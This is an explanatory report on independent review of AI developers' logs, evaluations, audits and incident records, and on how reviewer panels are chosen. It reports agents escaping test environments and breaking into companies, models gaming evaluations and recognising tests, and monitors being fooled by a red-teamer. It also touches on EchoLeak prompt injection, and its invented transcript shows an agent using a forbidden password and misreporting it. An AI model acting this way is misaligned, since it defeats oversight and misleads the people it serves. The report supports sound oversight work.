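# Independent expert review of AI logs, evaluations and incident records

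## What the records are and what it means to review them

Companies that build AI systems (developers) keep records of what those systems do. These records contain much of the evidence about whether a system is safe, but almost nobody outside the company can see them. Independent expert review is an attempt to address this by having technically skilled people who don't work for the developer read the records under some promise of confidentiality and publish their conclusions. Accountants have long done something similar with company books, but the practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and that evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts.

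The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of all this only because the companies chose to disclose it. They campaign for licensed outside verifiers and slightly overstate the case, since by their own account Hugging Face's security team had also spotted the intrusion, but the Anthropic break-ins fit their description well. Both developers later promised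 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but by November safety researchers thought OpenAI's version fell well short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That same month California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The public cannot read the records needed to check that count.

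### Four kinds of record

A log is any automatic record of what a system did. The most informative kind is the transcript, which covers one run of the system from start to finish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full transcript contains: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), its actions, and the time of each entry. It also recommends keeping logs from the ordinary software that passes the model's commands to tools and filters its inputs and outputs. In the short invented transcript below, a company has asked an agent to repair a sales report.

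| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | The nightly sales report has failed. Find the cause and fix it. Work only in the "reports" folder. |
| 09:14:20 | Chain of thought | The script cannot log in to the database. The password has probably expired. |
| 09:14:31 | Action | Search "reports" for a newer password |
| 09:14:32 | Result | No matches |
| 09:15:05 | Chain of thought | There may be a copy in "backup". My instructions limit me to "reports", but reading a file changes nothing. |
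| 09:15:11 | Action | Open the settings file in "backup" |
| 09:15:12 | Result | File contents, including an administrator's password |
| 09:15:40 | Action | Log in to the database as administrator and run the report |
| 09:15:58 | Result | Report complete |
| 09:16:10 | Message to user | Fixed. The report's login had expired, so I renewed it. |

The user sees only the top and bottom lines. A reviewer also sees that the agent left its folder, that the written reasoning mentioned the limit just before the agent crossed it, and that "renewed" is a false description of using someone else's password. The reviewer still cannot tell whether anyone had approved that password for agents, whether a monitoring system raised an alarm, or whether this happens in one run out of ten or one in a million. A transcript is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of why, because, as Ezell and colleagues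 note, what a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its actions.

It also matters who has had custody of a record. Logs usually come from the system under audit, and the agent, the developer or the company hosting it could alter them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest tampering it would survive. The agent's own account scores 0, so the closing message in the table can't be relied on by itself. Logs that the developer controls score 1, as would the rest of the table. A score of 2 requires cryptographic sealing with an outside witness, so that any later change can be detected, and a 3 requires hardware that prevents fabrication. A record that scores 3 can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings had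 stopped at exactly the recording instrument's size limit. Each of those readings could carry a valid seal and still cover only the beginning of the page.

Evaluation results are the second kind of record. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do and scores it by a set rule. A useful record includes the tasks, the scoring rule and the transcripts behind the scores. The score alone can mislead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. A good score might therefore mean that the model is safe or only that it recognised the test. A reviewer with the transcripts has some chance of telling which.

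An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, and the audit file contains whatever the auditor relied on. Brundage and colleagues would include training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some of these records can be public. In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research. It published its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the process and on the differences between the two, so readers can see where the reviewers changed their opinion.

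Incident records collect the evidence about an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment as harm. It classes events that could plausibly have led to such harm as hazards. Public databases of these events draw on news stories and voluntary reports, so they rarely contain logs. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the resulting gap with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices describe the flaw but don't establish whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults would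 presumably need different repairs.

### Why developers do not simply publish them

Reviewers seem necessary partly because companies have security and commercial reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help people defeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding some safety information, and also cites the commercial sensitivity of facts about computing power and training. Some information is withheld from reviewers too. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic by default does not share the architecture of its models with the METR staff in its offices, because evaluators may also work for other companies.

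Of the reasons for withholding records, trade secrecy is the most open to abuse. A person familiar with the developers' past dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information a reviewer needs to judge a risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). A company's claim of secrecy can therefore be honest and also help it avoid scrutiny, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive matters.

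Users also have a claim to secrecy, because transcripts contain their emails, documents and sometimes passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs (with the sensitive parts removed) for incident reports and fuller logs for investigators who request them. Privacy rules also limit how long transcripts are available for review. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Some events will therefore have no transcript to review, even if the developer is willing to cooperate.

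Even if every log were published, few people could use them. The experts who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should disclose more than they do, but conclude that openness alone cannot justify trust, because much of what matters is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

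### Four jobs under one name

"Review" covers at least four different jobs, and a panel that is good at one may be badly placed for another.

Testing a model means running it on chosen tasks and scoring what it does. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the procedures around the model as much as on the model itself. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (a reviewer who works inside the developer). Even so, the point holds because no test of a model can establish whether the company's monitors cover all the places where the model runs.

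Auditing a practice means comparing what the company does with what it has said it will do, or with some outside standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes this from three related terms. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation, and assessment covers both. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that an effective external audit must also end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. Reaching a determination requires a standard that the company could fail to meet.

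Investigating an event means working backwards from something that went wrong. It produces an explanation, held with more or less confidence, rather than a pass or fail. METR has urged developers to log agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious cases in more depth. A pass-or-fail audit would hardly address what "motives" drove the agents, which The Decoder reported would be a central question in those investigations.

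Deciding whether a risk is acceptable differs from all of these because more evidence does not settle it. Suppose reviewers establish that an agent evades its monitors in one run out of 10,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on who gains from the agent, who gets hurt when it goes wrong, and whether those people had any say. The report by Bengio and colleagues deliberately leaves this decision out, synthesising evidence for policymakers without making specific policy recommendations. In practice the developer decides, and Freedman and Hadfield object that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. The bill they support in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license technical experts to evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". Unless someone else sets those bounds, the experts would have to make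 a value judgement as well as conduct the audit.

### Who does the reviewing

Review by the developer is called first-party review, and it is still the norm. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic remains in-house. The staff know the systems best and can fix what they find, but they also work for a company that wants to release those systems.

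Beyond that, usage is inconsistent. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party audit is done by a contractor the developer hires, and a third-party audit by an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency buying the system, or someone that side has hired. It also warns that some people would call a consultant on the developer's payroll a "third party", even though the pay may disqualify the consultant as external oversight.

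Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, shows why the label matters. Faculty is outside the company, but Anthropic pays it, so it is second-party under the stricter definition. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company has said pooled or government money would be better.

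But a reviewer who meets the strict definition of a third party will usually see only public records, because developers grant access to private ones through contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on the most capable internal models of four developers, including their raw chains of thought, and no outsider could have obtained those without some kind of agreement. The industry therefore uses "third-party reviewer" more loosely, for any person or body outside the developer that examines its records and reports a conclusion. Meeting this looser definition doesn't show that a reviewer is independent, so independence needs its own measure.

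### Independence and public legitimacy

Independence means that reviewers are free from the influence of those they review. That influence can come through money, appointment (who picks the reviewers and can drop them), access (who decides what they see) and publication (who can delay, cut or block the findings). Developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic asks that an evaluator have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish, which lists independence separately from access and publication. Expertise is a separate matter, but access and publication belong in the definition, since a reviewer who takes no money but reads only what the company selects is not free of the company's influence.

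A reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. The Hugging Face investigators took no pay from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for running AI models, by the estimate in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat independence as a matter of degree. Their scale for who controls the auditor runs from a team that checks its own work, to another internal team that answers to the same managers, to an outside firm that the audited company pays, to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays and that can enforce its right to see the records. METR falls between the top two steps because the developers do not pay it but chose to let it in.

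Public legitimacy is a different property. It means the public's acceptance that a body is entitled to decide, together with the reasons that would justify that acceptance. People may accept a body they have no good reason to trust, or reject one they have good reason to trust. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It is about as financially independent as a reviewer can be. But no legislature or regulator appointed it to judge Anthropic on the public's behalf, and members of the public who dislike its conclusions cannot replace it.

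In the reverse case, a parliament might appoint a commission that has the formal right to speak for the public but sees only the files the developer hands over. A body can also have some of both. The *International AI Safety Report* gave its writers full discretion over its content, while representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised them and reviewed the drafts. The report therefore has a kind of indirect public mandate, through governments, but that mandate is to synthesise existing research and includes no right to open a developer's logs.

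## Deciding who should do the reviewing

A reviewer can be free of the developer's influence and still lack the skill to read its records. The skill needed depends on the question, and one record can raise several questions. In the invented transcript above, a database administrator could confirm that the agent used someone else's password, but explaining why would take someone who understands the model's training. Neither would have special authority on whether the company should keep using the agent.

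| Records | What reviewers must decide | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure | The subject of the test, test design, and how models pick up answers during training |
| Transcripts and incident records | What an agent did and why | Computer security, the agent's tools, and how training may have rewarded the behaviour |
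| Audit files | Whether a practice met a standard | Audit methods, security, company governance, and the standard itself |
| All of these, plus evidence about the people affected | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable | Estimates of likelihood and harm, and a judgement about who should bear them |

### Why a test score needs an expert

The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that test scores can need expert review even though a computer has already marked the answers. Developers widely used this set of 500 programming problems to report how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the description and the code and writes a fix, which must then pass tests that the model cannot see.

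OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an earlier version. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

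The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. One problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs, so models that correctly fixed the described bug often failed anyway. A programmer can confirm either fault by comparing the description with the tests, but it can't be detected from the score alone.

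The audit also found that, besides failing good work, the benchmark was passing some answers that the models had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its chain of thought contained memorized information from the software's release notes, including a name that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

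The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so we can't infer much from it about the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also had a stake in the result. It built the benchmark, its own models compete on it, and it chose both the problems to audit and the replacement it recommended, SWE-bench Pro. The finding is still believable because OpenAI was criticising its own product and the problems are public, so any programmer can check the examples. Outsiders couldn't do the same for a developer's audit of a secret test. OpenAI later found serious faults in the replacement too, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

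The engineers who looked for these same faults in 2024 were also experts, but they missed some. Finding those took twice as many people per problem, a second check, and a record of failed runs that showed where to look. A panel's qualifications are therefore a poor guide to its reliability unless the reader also knows how much work it did.

### Questions that need several kinds of expert

An incident usually raises questions that no single specialist can answer. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular rounds of training rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, reconstruct events from complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months,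 but suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. The work therefore divides fairly naturally between security specialists, who can establish what the agent did, and people with experience of training models, who can investigate why.

Auditing a company's practices takes an even wider range of people. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one part of a company can lead to wrong conclusions about the whole. Auditors might find the flagship product well controlled but never look at an internal version with broader permissions, or approve the security of the public service while the company stores the model itself carelessly. To avoid this, the lead auditor has to combine evidence about the models and their surrounding software, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.

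Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing role (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

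Some outside experts have the skill to review an experiment but not the equipment to repeat it. Before releasing its gpt-oss model for anyone to download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through retraining. Few organisations outside the large developers can run that experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice. This kind of review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the assessors still have to trust that the developer ran it as described.

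OpenAI has also asked subject specialists to devise biological scenarios, try them on models that don't refuse harmful requests, and score how far the answers would help a novice. Expertise could hinder this scoring, because a biologist can tell whether an instruction is correct but can only guess what a beginner could do with it. Checking that guess would require a trial with actual beginners.

### The case for experts only, and the case against

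Most of the case for an expert-only panel comes from the SWE-bench audit, because people who couldn't program would have had nothing to contribute to it. Secrecy is another reason. Brundage and colleagues note that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish. Speed also matters, since developers change their systems so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

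Secrecy and speed are weaker arguments than competence for excluding lay members. A lay member can sign the same confidentiality agreement as a virologist, so secrecy is a reason to keep the panel small. Speed is a reason to have a standing panel that already has access, although lay members would need time to learn the material.

One concern about relying on experts is that they may examine only what they know how to examine. In the survey by Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments measured what models can do, and a growing number measured tendencies such as deception. Comparatively few looked at how companies manage risk or whether staff feel able to raise concerns. This may partly reflect what developers were willing to show, but it is also to be expected in a field that recruits people who are good at testing models.

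Experts can also make value judgements without saying so. Brundage and colleagues' own paper has a mild example. They propose that audits cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found that it covered everything except cases that did not involve frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and cases without "very significant harms", such as a book on machine learning that contained invented citations. Leaving out the book is probably reasonable, but it required somebody to decide which harms were significant, and readers can easily overlook that decision because the comparison reads like a technical check.

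One way to test both arguments is to ask whether a second expert, given the same evidence, could show that the first expert was wrong. Judgments about whether a test was valid clearly meet this condition, since anyone can run the "get_annotation" test and see a correct solution fail. Judgments about what an agent did also meet it if the logs are complete. It is harder to check explanations of why the agent did it, but investigators can at least make predictions from them. If they blame a particular reward in training, the behaviour should fade when the developer retrains the model without that reward. In practice, only the developer may be able to run that check.

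An auditor's verdict depends on the standard applied. Two auditors can both verify that a company followed its release checklist but may well disagree about whether it has a good safety culture. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. They suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show how much a verdict depends on the auditor. Agreement wouldn't prove the auditors right, since the 2024 SWE-bench reviewers approved problems that later reviewers found faulty.

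More records cannot settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so that question fails the condition. Reviewers can still check how well a developer supports its estimate of the risk. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR first asked whether Anthropic had provided enough information, and tried to mark where the answer depends on evidence the public can't see.

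The case for experts therefore holds only for the first three questions, and only if somebody else has set the standard. On the fourth, experts can supply the estimates. Brundage and colleagues mention, without endorsing, a proposal that governments set a level of risk for companies to stay below and let private bodies find efficient ways to keep them below it. This would leave the value judgement to people whom voters can remove.

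### Who has the skills

A developer's own safety team can best explain an agent's behaviour because it knows how the company trained the model. But Brundage and colleagues point to research on close-knit teams whose members keep their doubts to themselves, and to commercial pressure on safety staff to narrow a review or approve a release early. A committee of the company's board can press for a delay but depends on others to read the records. Brundage and colleagues would send the board the full audit report, including the parts withheld from the public, so a committee is probably more useful for receiving a review than for conducting one.

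Among the nonprofits, METR has the broadest record on agents. Its risk report on four developers drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies about how they use agents internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Others are more specialised. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio works on biological risk.

To study whether tests of AI models can be trusted, Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks in August 2026 while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that models answered more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning, when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an expert could read an entire transcript and still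 miss the effect.

Commercial firms can offer more staff and long experience with audit procedure. Accenture, for example, could staff a large audit more easily than any of these nonprofits, but its general consultants would still need to work with specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest partnerships in which a lead auditor hires specialists and is responsible for the whole result. They also warn that it can become unclear who is responsible when many organisations share an audit.

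Universities may be the largest untapped source of reviewers. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have much of the technical skill needed, and Brundage and colleagues propose training them in auditing and paying them for part-time work. Part-timers would suit a defined technical task better than continuous oversight. Some will also be hoping for jobs at the companies they review.

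Government institutes have shown they can do this kind of technical work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Governments can also bring in people with security clearance. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts or adapt fast enough, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. They would leave most audits to private organisations, with governments setting minimum requirements and punishing negligence. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out those audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They may still be right about government hiring, but the difficulty is partly pay, which governments could change.

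### Six people in a company of thousands

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR was the only evaluator with this highest level of access at the time. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) put Anthropic's headcount at about 3,000 in December 2025. That is one reviewer for about every 500 employees, or for more than 500 if the company has grown since.

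Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that reviewers with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee, so six people who must also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up and will leave some records unread. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, but regards it as a pilot. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week, but he was praising the access and didn't address whether six people could do the work.

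The 500-to-one ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because many of those employees do work that no safety reviewer needs to examine. Chiodo's rule requires someone from each relevant role, not equal numbers. Even by that standard, six people are too few to cover model training, security, hardware, biology and company governance in any depth.

It is less clear that METR has trouble recruiting. Its progress report for March to June 2026 describes strong interest from candidates and new researchers from leading PhD programmes. METR has a reason to sound positive in a report to its supporters, but it also advertises base salaries competitive with the top AI companies. Base salaries don't include shares, and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in the field hold shares in the developers. One well-known nonprofit can evidently hire good people on these terms, but it is much more doubtful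 that a dozen organisations could do so at once from the same small pool. Hiring more reviewers also doesn't help if a developer refuses them access.

A narrow review can still discover a lot, which is the best reply to Krell. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Acting in place of an AI agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to the progress report, however, the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, which plan in writing, would find the attack very hard to repeat.

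Narrow reviews are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. The vulnerabilities were real regardless of how few people looked for them. If the researcher had found nothing, we would still know little about the parts of the system that the researcher didn't have time to examine in three weeks. Krell has seen the same thing in security audits, where two auditors' findings are sound in the areas they had time to examine and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A favourable review is therefore worth very little unless the reviewers state how much they examined.

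### Assurance levels and an auditing profession

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make that statement routine. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be, given the time and access available. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated the costs below.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought, and the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
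| 2: moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision they choose to examine | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
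| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, and sites they can inspect unannounced | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. They concede that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit, but argue that it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's new access at Anthropic brings its reviews closer to level 2, which also requires auditors to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered directly.

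The levels would make it harder to present three weeks of testing as a finding that nothing is wrong, but the public may still take it that way. Financial auditors have for decades faced what the paper calls an "expectations gap", in which people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors believe they promised less.

The paper proposes an accreditation programme to supply the auditors. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let them learn on the job. A nonprofit, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, would set standards and could withdraw accreditation. The paper also recommends some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Most audit organisations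 are far poorer than the companies they examine, and fear of a lawsuit could lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful.

Accreditation requires a standard to train people in, and Krywko found in September 2026 that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit. If laws or customers demand more audits than competent people can perform, auditors will cut corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore want public reports, at least every quarter, on the amount and quality of auditing capacity, so that governments can set any requirements based on a realistic estimate of supply.

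## Choosing the panel: competence, conflicts of interest and pay

So few people can review a developer's records that the developer will usually know the candidates already. It may have employed them or may buy other services from their firm. Whoever sets up a panel has to decide who appoints the members, what skills they need, which ties disqualify them, how long they serve, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Medicine has used a similar kind of panel for decades.

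### The data monitoring committee

In a clinical trial, doctors give some patients a new drug and others a placebo or the standard treatment, often without knowing which patient gets which. The company that funds the trial (the sponsor) wants the drug to succeed, but someone has to check whether it is killing patients. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee does this. It is a small group of outsiders who examine the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue the trial. Most members are doctors who treat the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Some committees also include an ethicist or a patient representative, but many consist entirely of experts.

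The committee and the sponsor agree a written charter before anyone looks at the results. It names the members and their financial interests, sets the dates of meetings and who may attend, and specifies how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial. The evidence threshold matters because early results vary by chance. A committee that tests a useless drug five times at the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of seeing a false benefit at least once. Charters therefore often require much stronger evidence at the early meetings, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. A panel that searches the same AI logs in many ways runs a similar risk of false alarms. Writing down beforehand what would count as a serious finding reduces that risk and makes it harder for the developer to argue afterwards that the finding doesn't matter.

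Each meeting has two parts. The sponsor's staff attend the open session, which covers recruitment, missing data and side effects for all patients combined. After they leave, the members hold a closed session and see the results for each group separately. An independent statistician, who has no other role in running the trial, prepares these tables and is often the only non-member in the room. The members normally give the sponsor only a recommendation, which may be a single sentence advising it to continue the trial unchanged.

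The sponsor does not see each group's results during the trial because it might act on them. If the drug were ahead, the sponsor might stop the trial early on a lead that was due to chance. If the drug were behind, the sponsor might change the definition of success. Doctors who knew the results might refuse to give anyone the placebo. In late 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial within days of telling investors how important the drug would be. Its executives had not seen the deaths by group, so they could not explain them away as the evidence built up.

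An AI developer can't be blinded to its own logs, so this protection carries over only in part. The panel can still keep the developer from knowing which records it has sampled, what it is searching for and what its members think of their early findings. It can also have its own version of the independent statistician. The person who extracts the transcripts should work for the panel, because if the developer's engineers do it, they in effect decide what the panel reads.

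The committee that monitors a drug trial is a weaker model for appointing and paying reviewers, because the sponsor usually chooses the members, pays them and can reject their advice. The arrangement seems to work tolerably well, probably because the members have careers elsewhere and drug regulators later examine the full results. Reviewers of AI records have less of this protection.

### Who appoints the members, and for what skills

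Developers still choose most of their own reviewers. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI also approves each staff member the nonprofit Transluce will send to work there, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

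In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that should not be called audits. Its priority at the time was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use.

A government agency or the kind of accreditation body that Brundage and colleagues propose could appoint panels instead. Either would prevent a developer from shopping for a lenient reviewer, but would also concentrate power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in who oversees it, but the concern is reasonable because a body that chose every reviewer could exclude whole schools of thought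 about AI risk.

The developer needs some right to object, since it can't be expected to open its records to a competitor's employee. The appointing body could let it challenge a candidate in writing on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and then rule on the challenge. That would be slower than letting the developer choose, so the body would need a list of approved candidates before any incident.

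For an incident involving an agent, a panel of five might include a security specialist, someone who has trained large models, a statistician, an expert on the software the agent attacked, and a chair with experience of running investigations. It could call in a biologist or another specialist when a question required one. A larger panel would cover more subjects but give more people access to confidential records.

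Someone on the panel also has to keep those records safe. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and it deserves credit for disclosing the incidents. A reviewer that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so an appointing body should ask about a candidate's security before discussing its research.

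### Ties that disqualify a member

The easiest rule is that reviewers should not own shares in the company they review, because they could lose money if a bad report delays its next product. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning excludes anyone who is negotiating for a job at the company or whose spouse has one.

Business ties are harder to handle because they usually belong to the reviewer's employer. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in an open letter that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". As quoted by The Straits Times, the letter sets three minimum conditions for the organisations that do this work. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these organisations or have other significant commercial business with them, and the organisations should accept no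 payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on the same day. Accenture does not appear to break the conditions on ownership or contingent pay, but it is hard to see how it could meet the one on commercial business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants help to sell.

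Anthropic argues that Accenture is a good choice because it understands how businesses use AI. That experience could be valuable, and Accenture has a reason to look for faults, since its clients will complain to it when Claude misbehaves. But it would probably prefer to learn of them privately. Having Accenture review OpenAI instead would not remove the problem, because Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

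### How long members should serve

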